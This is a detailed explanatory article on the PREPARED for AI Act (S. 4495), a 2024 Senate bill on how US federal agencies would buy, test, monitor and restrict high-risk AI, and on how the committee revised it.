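# The PREPARED for AI Act on how US federal agencies buy and use AI

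## What was the PREPARED for AI Act, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) was a bill in the United States Senate that would have set rules for how federal agencies buy, develop and use artificial intelligence. PREPARED stands for "Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, introduced the bill on June 11, 2024, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The committee approved a revised text that July. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

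The bill would have bound federal agencies directly, and companies only through their contracts with those agencies. Before buying AI for a sensitive purpose, an agency would have had to write certain terms into the contract. A company that sold AI only to banks or to the public would have had no obligations under the bill. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost, therefore found that the bill imposed no mandate on the private sector. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs agreed in its report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024).

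The bill has two versions. Peters filed the first, the introduced version, in June 2024. The committee adopted a replacement, the reported version, on July 31 and sent it to the Senate on December 16. "The bill" ordinarily means the reported version, since that was its final form.

### How agencies buy technology, and who can give them orders

Agencies buy most goods and services, including software, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rulebook for planning purchases, inviting and comparing offers, and writing contracts. The FAR also supplies standard clauses, which bind the vendor once they are in a signed contract. A small interagency body, the FAR Council, amends the rulebook. The introduced version of the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) spelled out that agencies also acquire AI through special purchasing authorities outside the FAR and by obtaining open-source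 software or freeware.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues management memoranda that agencies must follow. But OMB can act only on authority it already has from a statute or the president, and a later administration can rewrite or withdraw a memorandum without asking Congress. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it. Congress can also assign work to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which OMB cannot do. The difference mattered because OMB had issued M-24-10, a memorandum covering much of the same ground, less than three months before Peters filed the bill.

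Both texts built on three earlier measures. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy AI in government and directed agencies to inventory their AI uses. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which Peters led, required the inventories by statute and required OMB to issue guidance. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, called for the rules that became M-24-10. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

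The bill classified AI by use case rather than by model. A use case is the way and context in which an agency deploys AI to achieve a specific objective. A use was high-risk if the AI's outputs were a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services, or for decisions that substantially affect safety. The same language model could therefore be high-risk when it helps decide who gets a disability payment, but not when it tidies up meeting notes. Most of the bill's heavier duties applied only to high-risk uses.

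The "developer" is whoever designs, codes or produces the AI, including anyone who materially modifies another developer's product. The "deployer" is whoever operates it, for themselves or for someone else. An agency that runs a purchased system itself is therefore the deployer, but if it pays a contractor to run the system, the contractor is the deployer.

### The committee's case

The Senate committee argued that many agencies lack the money, technical staff and internal oversight to build AI themselves, so they outsource the work to vendors and then depend on systems whose decisions they cannot explain. Without minimum standards for these purchases, an agency may not get the information it needs to judge whether a product suits its purpose. The committee cited only one source for these claims, a September 2023 report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and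 gave no figures on how often federal agencies face these problems.

Still, the reasoning is plausible, since a vendor is most willing to answer questions while it wants the contract. This reasoning explains why the bill emphasizes what an agency must demand before it signs and what it must test before it turns the system on.

The committee then gave three examples of automated systems that had harmed Americans, each with a footnote to news reporting. Those reports are worth checking, because a harm supports this bill only if a federal agency bought or used the system.

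### The opioid score

The committee's first example was an addiction-assessment model that it said "wrongfully denied painkillers" to patients in severe pain. The model is NarxCare, made by Appriss, now called Bamboo Health, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. NarxCare uses state prescription registries to give doctors scores for a patient's risk of misusing drugs.

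WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a Michigan graduate student with endometriosis. On her fourth day in hospital, a staff member told her that she would get no more opioids and mentioned the high scores in her chart. Her gynecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Her scores were probably high because the registry listed her two sick dogs' sedatives and opioids under her name. Appriss told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score, and that a score should never replace a doctor's judgment. People made the decision to deny Kathryn opioids, but they could not check the scores they were given.

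The buyers were states. At least eight had signed up for the machine-learning version of the score, and doctors, hospitals and pharmacies consulted it. The Justice Department had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the state registries, but the bill's duties covered what federal agencies themselves develop, buy or use, not the state programs they help to fund. The bill would therefore not have helped Kathryn. Its duties could have applied if a federal hospital had consulted the score, since an agency would then have been the user.

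### The asylum case

The committee went beyond its sources here when it wrote that a US immigration court "deployed an AI-powered translation tool" and that the bad translation led to a Pashto-speaking Afghan being wrongly denied asylum. If that happened, the bill would clearly have been relevant, since the immigration courts are part of the Justice Department.

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), one of the two reports in the committee's footnote, gives a different account. A woman had said in her interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to place others with her, and a judge rejected the claim over the discrepancy. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The article does not state that the court ran the tool. Neither does the other report, PBS News Hour's *Translation technology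 jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), in which an anonymous translator describes what appears to be the same case but gives the language as Dari. The tool could have belonged to a contractor, an aid group or the applicant's own helpers, and the bill would not have applied in the last two cases.

The wider worry also applies to federal agencies. Rest of World noted that several translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertise machine translation, and that officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services had instructions to run asylum applicants' social media posts through Google Translate. The bill would cover uses like these, though in cases less clear than the pronoun one, a lawyer could dispute whether a translation was "a principal basis" for the decision.

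It is hard to say how common the problem is. In The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed to a broad lack of transparency about such tools in immigration processing. The article also cites one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. That figure is one person's impression, and his group refuses to use machine translation.

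### The mortgage software

The committee's last example was Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy about half of all US mortgages. It said that an AI algorithm they use "has been shown to deny applicants of color" with backgrounds similar to those of white applicants, and that their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), lacks insight into the scoring.

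The evidence was The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage Approval Algorithms* (2021), a statistical study of more than two million applications for conventional home loans in 2019. With 17 factors held constant, lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants, and 40% more likely to reject Latino applicants. The American Bankers Association objected that the public data, which omit credit scores, could not explain why the gaps exist. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has access to credit scores, found in its own analysis that accounting for them did not eliminate the disparities.

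So the disparity in lenders' decisions looks real, but The Markup could not study the results from Fannie's and Freddie's software, because the bureau removes them from the public data. It is also doubtful how much the software relied on AI. GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025) found that the two companies' systems do not use AI to decide whether a loan is eligible for purchase, although machine learning produces some of the inputs. It also found that the lender makes the credit decision.

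The claim about the regulator became firmer as others repeated it. The Markup attributed to one former federal housing official the view that the FHFA did not appear to know exactly how the software scores people, beyond broad strokes. CBS News' *How biased mortgage lending keeps people of color locked out* left out both the official and the word "appear", and the committee also presented the claim as fact. Fannie and Freddie had responded that the FHFA and the housing department regularly review their algorithms, and GAO confirmed that the FHFA has specifically examined automated underwriting.

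The bill probably would not have covered any of this. Fannie and Freddie are not federal agencies in the ordinary sense, though the point was at least arguable because the statutory definition that the drafters borrowed includes "Government controlled" corporations, and the FHFA is the companies' conservator as well as their regulator. The FHFA itself was a supervisor here, not a user of AI. The introduced version of the bill covered independent regulatory agencies, a group in which title 44 of the US Code expressly lists the FHFA, but the reported version excluded them. The committee had therefore already removed the FHFA from the bill when it cited the FHFA as an example of an uninformed agency.

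None of the three examples is a confirmed case of a federal agency buying or running the software at fault, though the asylum case comes closest. Such cases may still have existed, since outsiders often had no way to find out what agencies were using. That lack of information was a decent argument for the bill's disclosure rules, and arguably a better one than the examples.

### Who endorsed it

Four organizations backed the bill when it was introduced, and the committee published their reasons in its press release *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted transparency and risk evaluation written into law so that agencies would make better-informed purchases. The founders of the AI Procurement Lab said that federal purchasing traditionally promotes price, competition and innovation, none of which provides the expertise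 or oversight that AI risk requires. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, liked the role the bill gave technical standards. The Transparency Coalition stressed openness about "inputs" and the protection of private data.

*Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill*, which the committee published after its vote, adds a statement of support from IBM's federal business. In it, two executives praised the risk-based approach and wrote that the government's purchasing power "can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". IBM sells to agencies, so it had an interest in a single clear set of requirements, but it was also volunteering to meet them. The other four statements repeat those of June word for word, although the committee had since rewritten the bill, so they are best read as support for the introduced version.

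### The thirteen sections

The reported version combined restrictions with help for agencies that wanted to buy more technology and buy it faster. An estimate printed by the Senate committee put spending under the bill at $86 million from 2025 to 2029. Of that, $77 million would go to two pilot purchasing programs meant to provide this help, and $9 million to new policies and reports.

| Section | Content |
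|---|---|
| 1 | Short title |
| 2 | Definitions |
| 3 | OMB's duty to help agencies carry out the act and to brief Congress |
| 4 | A review of the FAR for AI purchases; mandatory contract terms for high-risk uses |
| 5 | A council of agencies' Chief AI Officers; OMB guidance and templates; procedures for reporting "adverse outcomes", meaning AI behavior or malfunctions that lead to a listed harm, such as injury or the wrongful denial of a benefit |
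| 6 | A Chief AI Officer, responsible for the use of AI, in each agency; AI governance boards in the largest ones |
| 7 | Risk evaluation of AI uses; vendor documentation, testing, monitoring and waivers for high-risk uses |
| 8 | Bans on reading emotions from faces, on acting against people because of traits inferred from biometric data, and on social scoring |
| 9 | Encouragement for large agencies to set up labs for new purchasing methods |
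| 10 | A five-year pilot for buying commercial technology in three phases, with contracts of up to $25 million |
| 11 | A five-year pilot for research and prototypes, with contracts of up to $10 million |
| 12 | Annual reports on obstacles to testing AI; shared testing tools; a study of extremely low-risk uses |
| 13 | Fuller public inventories of AI uses; regular GAO reports on risk classification and trends |

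## What would agencies have had to do before buying or using high-risk AI?

Each agency would have decided which of its AI uses were high-risk, and most of its duties under the bill would have depended on that decision. For a high-risk use, the agency would have had to put certain terms in the contract, collect documents from the vendor, test the system before relying on it and monitor it afterwards. For other uses, it would have had to do little more than evaluate the risk and list the use in its inventory.

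### The high-risk test

Section 7(a)(3) of the reported Senate version set out the uses that an agency would have had to class as high-risk, at a minimum. A use would have qualified if it met either the rights part or the safety part of the test.

Under the rights part of the definition, a use was high-risk if the AI's outputs were a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on a person or community. The effect had to be on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to things like education, housing, credit and jobs; or access to critical government services, including the ability to apply for them. Under the safety part, the outputs had to be a principal basis for a decision that substantially affected, or could substantially affect, the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems) or strategic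 assets such as classified information.

Agencies were familiar with the division. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that M-24-10 sorted AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses.

The bill did not define the key term "principal basis". M-24-10 used the same phrase, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the advocacy group whose research the Senate committee had cited, objected in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) that it was too narrow. The same concern applies to the bill, because an AI output can influence an official's decision without being a principal basis for it.

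The most useful official explanation of "principal basis" came two years later, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* by Scott Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. OMB had kept the phrase in M-25-21, the April 2025 memorandum that replaced M-24-10. Kupor's test is what actually justifies a decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official examines the underlying record and reaches a conclusion from it. If officials simply ratify the output, it is a principal basis, even with formal human approval. A score that nobody can trace back to the applicant's own answers probably counts too.

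Kupor was writing about hiring, in a memo that urged agencies to adopt more AI, and he noted that his views were not official OMB determinations. But his reasoning also applies to benefits, and it is consistent with OMB's statement in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. It also shows that much would have depended, under the bill, on whether an agency was honest about how its staff actually work.

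### A benefits agency buys a scoring system

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that scores each claim for the likelihood that the claimant is ineligible. Examiners will see the scores and usually deny the claims with the highest ones. They can overrule a score, but with only a few minutes per file, they rarely will. The score is a principal basis for denying a government benefit, so the use is high-risk.

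Simple software could count as AI under the bill. Part of the bill's definition came from a 2019 defense act, and OMB reads the same definition broadly enough to cover simple statistical models such as logistic regression, according to Friedler and Selbst.

If the bill had become law on January 1, 2025, the agency would have faced these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | Deadline for a process to identify high-risk uses |
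| September 28, 2025 | Section 7 applies to AI already in use, on one reading |
| January 1, 2026 | Contract terms, vendor documentation and monitoring become mandatory for high-risk uses; deadline for certifying whether each existing use is high-risk |
| April 1, 2026 | Deadline for the FAR Council to update the purchasing rules for AI |
| July 1, 2026 | Pre-deployment duties begin |

For every AI use, an agency would first have had to identify the purpose, expected benefits and potential risks, and plan to review them periodically. If it found a system high-risk, it would also have had to consider whether it needed separate impact assessments on issues such as privacy, civil rights and accessibility. It would then have had to include in its inventory an explanation of the classification that a reasonable person would find sufficient.

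### Terms in the contract

From January 1, 2026, the agency would have had to write certain terms into the contract to buy the software for this use. One would have required the vendor to disclose the AI's intended purpose and any potential risks. If the vendor had built its score to pick out files for a closer look, the agency would have learned before signing that its own planned use was different.

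The contract would also have had to require the vendor to use the latest AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing risks. It sets no threshold for compliance, so a duty to "utilize" it would have been hard to enforce against a vendor that had made some effort.

Other terms would have protected the agency's data. Claim files hold medical and financial details, and a vendor might want to use them to improve the product it sells to other customers. The agency would have had to keep its rights to government data, including modified versions, and protect the data from "unauthorized disclosure and use to subsequently train" commercial products. It is unclear whether "unauthorized" also applies to the training. If it does, the agency could have allowed the vendor to train on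 the files. The vendor would also have had to keep non-public government data separate from all other data, either physically or through secure copies with strict access controls.

The remaining terms covered continuing tests, documentation and notice of adverse outcomes, including an explanation of the cause and the related data. The contract also had to state that the agency "may consider" suspending the AI if its risks outweighed its benefits. This term is weak because an agency can always consider suspension. The bill as introduced had given agencies the right to suspend the AI.

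Agencies might have had to draft these contract terms with little help. OMB's model template for AI purchases was due on January 1, 2026, the same day the terms would have become mandatory, and the FAR Council had another three months to update its rules. In the meantime, vendors could have faced different wording at each agency. The bill would also have created an incentive to sign contracts early, because a contract signed in December 2025 would have needed none of these terms.

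### Documents from the vendor

Section 7(b) listed five kinds of documentation that an agency had to require before it developed, bought or used AI for a high-risk purpose:

- the types of data sources behind the AI's training, whether the data came from licensed material, the safety, bias and fairness problems to expect from it, and any steps to reduce them
- the methods for evaluating how well the AI performs its intended task
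- evidence that someone had evaluated and managed the risks, including bias
- information on how the vendor collects, manages and protects data
- the AI's known limitations and, where applicable, guidelines for its use

The agency's Chief AI Officer would have judged whether the vendor's documents were sufficient. The vendor would have had to update them after any material change, though routine software fixes would not normally have counted as material. The agency would have been allowed to use the information only to judge whether the AI met the agency's needs and the bill's requirements, and to look for harms, cyber threats and security weaknesses.

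The performance evaluation and the known limitations would probably have been the most valuable items for the scoring system. For example, a vendor that had tested its score only on claims from one state would have had to describe that evaluation. The duty on training data was looser. It covered "types of data sources", so a vendor might have satisfied that part with a phrase like "public records and licensed databases".

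The bill also left a gap in who had to supply the documents. An agency had to demand them from the deployer, in consultation with the developer, "if the deployer is not the agency". But the benefits agency runs the software itself, as is common when agencies buy software, so it is the deployer, and read literally, the bill required nobody to submit anything. The drafters plainly did not intend this, since the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs described the documents as ones that agencies must obtain from both developers and deployers. The contract could have closed the gap, because its mandatory terms included providing documentation at the agency's request.

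### Before the system decides a claim

From July 1, 2026, section 7(d) barred an agency from deploying or using high-risk AI until it had completed a further set of steps.

The most demanding requirement was a test in "an operational, real-world setting", with safeguards for privacy, security and civil rights. The agency would have had to find out whether the AI could meet its objectives and, as far as practicable, how likely and how severe adverse outcomes would be. The testing needed depends on how the AI is used. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on M-24-10, gives the example of a text summarizer, which needs very different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications.

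It is somewhat unclear how an agency could have tested AI in real operations before it was allowed to use it. M-25-21 later dealt with this by exempting limited pilots from its minimum practices, but the bill had no such exemption. The benefits agency's safest course would have been to run the software alongside its examiners for a few months without showing them the scores. It could then have compared the scores with the examiners' decisions and checked whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups of claimants.

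The agency would also have had to write rules for its staff on human involvement in the decisions and on "reasonable plain-language notice" about them. The Chief AI Officer would have decided the details with the program's manager, so one agency might have required an examiner to read every file before a denial, while another required a supervisor to check a sample. Claimants would have received some notice that AI played a part, but section 7 would not have given them a right to opt out or to have a human decide their claim.

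Agencies would have had to consult affected communities and the public only "if appropriate". It would be hard to call consultation inappropriate for a system that denies people benefits, but the agency would have made that judgment itself.

The bill was more specific about staff training. Examiners would have had to learn to interpret the scores accurately, avoid relying on them too much, recognize when to override them, and interrupt the system and report problems. The agency would have had to document that staff had completed the training before they used the AI. This is a sensible response to the "principal basis" problem, since human review fails mainly because examiners defer to a score out of habit. But training alone would not have given examiners more than a few minutes per file.

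Finally, the agency had to use the documents and test results to decide whether the benefits of the use outweighed its risks. The initial risk evaluation had to come before the purchase, but the real-world test and this final decision had to come only before deployment. By then the agency might have spent millions on the software and would have had a strong reason to approve it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs said the bill would make agencies assess and address risks before "buying and deploying" AI, which was true only of the initial evaluation.

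The cost estimate in the Senate committee's report did not list testing separately, and the $9 million for new policies and reports would not have paid for many serious real-world tests. But M-24-10 already required similar tests, so the bill may have added little to the cost of testing.

### Monitoring and adverse outcomes

Section 7(f) would have required each Chief AI Officer to set up ongoing tests, a reporting system, and protocols for suspending or shutting down high-risk AI. At least once a year, the officer would also have had to review the agency's efforts to reduce risks. These duties would have begun on January 1, 2026, six months before the pre-deployment duties.

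Suppose the vendor updates the software in the autumn of 2026, and the new version gives bad scores to people who recently changed their names. Two hundred eligible claimants lose their benefits. This is an adverse outcome because the term covered biased behavior as well as malfunctions.

Section 5(h) required OMB to write procedures for such cases by January 1, 2026. If the agency or the vendor noticed the problem, it had to tell the other "promptly", which the bill did not define. The agency then had to work with the vendor to resolve the problem and make it less likely to recur. OMB's procedures also had to ensure that agencies shared the information appropriately, so another agency with the same software could have checked its own denials.

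Section 5(h) did not require anyone to tell the two hundred claimants about the error. Agencies had a general duty to employ people able to "review and provide redress for erroneous decisions", but a claimant who did not know about the error might never have asked for a review. For a specific adverse outcome, the agency head could also waive the duties to notify the vendor and fix the problem. The waiver required a written justification and advance notice to OMB, but the bill did not limit the acceptable reasons.

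### Waivers

An agency could also have excused itself from one or more of the pre-deployment steps. Under section 7(i), after a human had assessed the risks, the agency's head or a designated deputy would have had to determine in writing that meeting the requirement would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, create an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work, or harm national security. For instance, if the benefits agency faced a huge backlog after a hurricane, it might have argued that it could not wait for a full test.

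The waiver had to include a plan for complying within the year, and the agency had to send the waiver to OMB and the relevant congressional committees within 15 days. OMB would then review whether the agency had granted it improperly, although the bill did not expressly let OMB cancel it. After one year, the agency had to comply or stop using the AI. It could not waive the contract terms, the vendor documentation, the monitoring or the bans in section 8.

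### Three banned uses

Section 8 prohibited three uses, whatever their benefits. It had no delayed start date, so the bans would have applied from the day of enactment.

The bill would have barred agencies from using AI to map a person's facial features to assign them an emotion and "potentially take action" against them. For example, the benefits agency could not have used AI to look for nervous faces in video interviews with claimants.

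The bill would also have barred agencies from inferring someone's race, political opinion, religion, union status, sexual orientation or "other personal trait" from biometric data, and then categorizing and acting against them on that basis. The exception was inferring age in investigations of child sexual abuse. Matching a claimant's face to an identity photo would probably have remained legal, since it identifies the person without inferring a trait.

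The last ban was on social scoring, which meant rating a person's trustworthiness or social standing, based on their personality or their behavior in several contexts over time, in a way that may lead to discriminatory outcomes. The ban would have allowed a score based on the contents of a claim. But the system could have become illegal if the vendor added social media posts and shopping records to produce a general "honesty" rating.

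Commenters on M-24-10 had asked OMB for similar bans, including on emotion recognition and biometric categorization. OMB declined, saying its rules already addressed their concerns while allowing beneficial uses of AI. The bill's sponsors evidently thought a few uses were bad enough that agencies should not be allowed to weigh them case by case.

### Drafting problems in section 7

Section 7 had some errors that the Senate would have needed to fix. The most confusing was probably the deadline for systems already in use. Suppose the benefits agency had already been using its scoring software when the bill became law. Section 7(k) applied the section's requirements to that software within 270 days, by September 28, 2025. But the documentation and monitoring duties did not begin until January 1, 2026, and the pre-deployment duties did not begin until July 1, 2026.

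Section 7(k) could be read as requiring existing systems to comply early, up to nine months before new ones. The Senate committee's report supports this reading, describing section 7(k) as a 270-day deadline for complying with all of section 7. But an agency had until January 1, 2026, to certify which existing uses were high-risk, so it could have had to meet the high-risk requirements before it had to know whether they applied. It might also have had to switch off a working system until it finished the tests or obtained a waiver. Section 7(k) could also be read as only confirming that older systems were covered, with each requirement keeping its own start date. That would have been more workable, but the 270-day deadline would have had almost no effect. The bill as introduced had a milder form of the same conflict. The committee made it worse by delaying the pre-deployment requirements from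 12 months to 18 without changing the 270-day deadline.

Section 7(d)(2) contains a smaller error. It required agencies to obtain the documentation "described in subsection (b)(2)", but the list of documents is in (b)(1). Paragraph (b)(2) covers the Chief AI Officer's judgment of whether the documents are sufficient. The U.S. Senate's clean copy of the committee amendment contains the same mistake. The citation may be left over from an earlier draft, since the list for high-risk uses was in a paragraph (b)(2) in the introduced version. The error would have had little effect because it was clear which documents the drafters meant.

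Section 7(e)(2) was a more serious weakness. Suppose the benefits agency concludes from its tests that the scoring system does more harm than good and that it cannot effectively reduce the risks. The bill provided only that the agency "may decide to reevaluate the use case", either indefinitely or until it had put appropriate measures in place. It did not require the agency to keep the system switched off during the reevaluation, though the drafters may have assumed that it would. Section 7(d)(7) required only that the agency make a determination, whatever the answer. An agency could therefore have found that the risks outweighed the benefits and gone ahead.

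The bill did not expressly require an agency to stop using AI that got a terrible result on a test. M-24-10 was firmer, since it directed agencies not to use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks, as OMB noted in its reply to commenters. The bill's waiver rule was also firmer, because an agency that skipped a test under a waiver had to stop using the AI if it still could not comply after a year.

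### Who would have enforced it

The bill contained no penalty for an agency that broke these rules. Section 3 required OMB to "facilitate" the bill's implementation and to brief Congress every year. OMB could choose whether to issue binding or nonbinding guidance. The relevant congressional committees could ask to see how an agency had weighed benefits against risks, and the supporting documents. Within two years, GAO would have reviewed compliance with the documentation rules. It would also have reported annually on whether agencies were classifying their uses of AI appropriately.

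These checks could have embarrassed an agency, and Congress could have responded by cutting its budget. But GAO can only recommend changes, and a congressional committee can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. A claimant might have sued, arguing that the agency broke the law by denying a claim with an untested system, though the bill did not expressly create a right to sue. Vendors would have been easier to hold accountable than agencies. If the maker of the scoring software had breached its contract by training its commercial product on claim files, the agency could have used the usual remedies for breach of contract.

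## How did the Senate committee change the bill, and why did it not become law?

Some of the weak points in the bill's enforcement came from the Senate committee's changes. The version that Peters filed in June 2024 made OMB responsible for compliance, gave agencies a contractual right to suspend a system, and banned any use that an agency found too dangerous. On July 31, the committee replaced the whole text with a version that was narrower and in most places less strict. The bill still got no Republican votes in the committee, and the full Senate never took it up.

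### The two versions side by side

The U.S. Senate printed both texts in one document in December 2024. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, high, medium and low | High-risk or not |
| Independent regulatory agencies | Covered | Excluded |
| Vendor documents | A basic set for any AI, if the Chief AI Officer thought it necessary; a fuller set for medium risk and above | One shorter set, for high-risk uses only |
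| Suspending the AI | The contract gives the agency the right to do so | The contract states that the agency "may consider" it |
| OMB's role | Ensure that agencies comply within a year | "Facilitate" compliance |
| Freedom of Information Act | An exemption for some information | No special exemption |
| AI governance boards | Every agency | The largest agencies |
| Benefits and risks | Identify both | Also decide, before high-risk use, whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
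| Waivers | One year, renewable | One year, then comply or stop |

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in its summary that the new text focused "more narrowly on high risk AI use cases" and updated the definitions of "adverse outcome", "deployer" and "developer". The summary did not mention the new definition of "agency", which arguably mattered more. That change removed the independent regulators from the bill, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee gave no reason. It may have wanted to protect these agencies' independence from the White House, since the bill relied heavily on OMB guidance. Section 13 still required OMB to explain how "regulatory agencies" should take part in the AI inventories, which looks like a leftover from the earlier draft.

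### From four risk classes to one test

The introduced version required each agency to build a classification system with at least four levels of risk. The agency had to publish the system online, with its method and with examples in language that affected people could easily understand. The reported version distinguished only between high-risk uses and all others, and it no longer required agencies to publish their method.

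The committee's removal of the medium-risk class probably mattered little, because each agency could have decided for itself where low risk ended and medium risk began. Vendors of medium-risk AI would have had to supply detailed documents, but an agency that wanted to avoid the paperwork could have classified nearly everything below high risk as low risk. Its Chief AI Officer could then have exempted selected low-risk uses from some or all of the bill's requirements, with a public justification for each. The committee also removed this exemption power and asked instead for a study of extremely low-risk uses.

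The committee's removal of the "unacceptable" class was a bigger loss. The introduced version required an agency to put a use in that class if it learned, for example from a test, that the use was "a clear threat to human safety or rights" that it could not adequately or practicably reduce. The agency then could not develop, buy or use AI for that purpose. If the benefits agency's tests showed that its scoring software kept rejecting eligible claimants, and the vendor could not fix it, the agency would probably have had to stop using the software. Under the reported version, the agency "may decide to reevaluate the use case".

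The committee also removed a possible conflict between two deadlines. The introduced version gave agencies a year to develop their classification systems, but after 180 days it barred any agency that had not complied with that section from developing, buying or using AI. On one reading, an agency that was on schedule would have had to stop using all its AI, including harmless tools such as spam filters, for up to six months.

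### What vendors no longer had to disclose

The introduced version required much more technical detail than the committee's version. The basic set of documents would have covered the AI's architecture, the computing resources used to train it, the source and size of its data, and an estimate of its energy use. For medium- and high-risk uses, the vendor would also have had to state the number of parameters, describe the training algorithms and environmental impact, and report the demographic distribution of the data.

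Some of these cuts were sensible. A parameter count or an energy estimate would hardly help the benefits agency decide whether a score is accurate, and a small vendor that builds on another company's model may not know either figure.

But the committee also removed the requirement that vendors disclose test results. The introduced version required them to disclose accuracy, precision (how many of the flagged cases are correct), recall (how many of the true cases the system finds) and fairness metrics, along with results on test data. The reported version required only "a description of the methodologies" for evaluating performance. A vendor could have explained how it tested its software without revealing how well the software performed. The agency could still have asked for the results, but the bill would not have required it to.

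The committee did, however, drop rather than correct a faulty exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The introduced version was meant to exempt the vendors' documents, but it mistakenly cited a paragraph about a GAO review of the documentation rules. Without the exemption, journalists could have requested the vendors' documents, though the act's ordinary protection for trade secrets and confidential business information would have kept many of them private.

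### Weaker duties for OMB and weaker contract terms

The introduced bill required OMB to "ensure" within a year that agencies had implemented it. The committee changed "ensure" to "facilitate", a duty OMB could have met by doing very little. This was probably the most important change to enforcement, because OMB was the only body in the bill with the power to give agencies orders.

The original bill would have given agencies the right to suspend an AI system if its risks to rights or safety became unacceptable, or if the deployer had failed to comply with a new edition of the NIST risk framework 180 days after its publication. Losing this right may have made only a modest practical difference, since federal contracts commonly let the government end a purchase for its own convenience. Still, a clear right to suspend would have let an agency pause a system without cancelling the contract or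 arguing with the vendor about what "may consider" means.

### What became stricter

The committee added the requirement that agencies decide, before using high-risk AI, whether its benefits outweighed its risks. It also expanded the real-world test to cover adverse outcomes; the test in the introduced version covered only whether the AI could meet its objectives. This would have made agencies more likely to discover problems. But the committee also removed the "unacceptable" class, so agencies would have been freer to ignore the problems they found.

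The changes to waivers were also mixed. The introduced version let an agency head renew a waiver every year, without limit. The reported version ended that and added the compliance plan and OMB's review, but it made the first waiver easier to get. The introduced version required every waiver to be in the national security interests of the United States, which a benefits agency with a backlog would have found hard to claim. The committee made national security one of three alternative grounds and also let designated deputies sign waivers.

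Two smaller changes also made the bill tougher. The committee removed agency heads' power to waive the contract terms on government data. It also required agencies that left a classified or sensitive use out of their public inventory to publish an unclassified summary of that use. The introduced version had required only a count of sensitive uses left out.

### The two purchasing pilots

The committee barely changed the two pilots. Its main edit was to write that an agency "may, if desired," use them, although they were already optional. Both covered commercial technology in general, not only AI.

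In the first pilot, an agency would describe a general need and invite companies to propose products that they already sold or were developing for the commercial market. The purchase would then run in three phases:

1. For up to a year, the chosen companies show that their ideas are feasible and useful.
2. For up to another year, they agree with the agency on a timeline and on who owns the intellectual property, and try the product on a small scale.
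3. The agency pays one or more of them up to the rest of the contract amount to put the product into full use.

If no product was good enough for the third phase, the agency could stop and use the remaining money for a revised invitation. No contract could exceed $25 million.

A phased contract would have suited the benefits agency well, because the agency could have tried several vendors' scores on claims from a few offices before committing most of the money. The contract terms for high-risk AI would still have applied.

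The second pilot was for research and prototypes, with contracts of up to $10 million. Agencies had to use small businesses as far as practicable and could adapt the intellectual property terms to each project. If a project succeeded, the agency could give the same company a follow-on contract, but only if the agency had announced this possibility at the start.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost $86 million over 2025–2029, including $55 million for the three-phase program and $22 million for the research program. It made the rough assumptions that agencies would need two years to update their procedures, and that the whole government would then sign one contract of the maximum size each year under each pilot. Each pilot was to last five years after the FAR Council wrote the rules for it, so at that rate the contracts would eventually have totaled $175 million. The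 pilots could have cost far more if they had been popular, and the bill would have cost very little if agencies had ignored them. In either case, Congress would have had to appropriate the money.

### The committee vote

The bill was on the committee's agenda for July 24, 2024, along with more than 40 other items. According to *Business Meeting on July 24, 2024*, by the committee's chief clerk, Laura Kilbride (2024), the committee voted on only one of them that day, a bill on stock trading by members of Congress.

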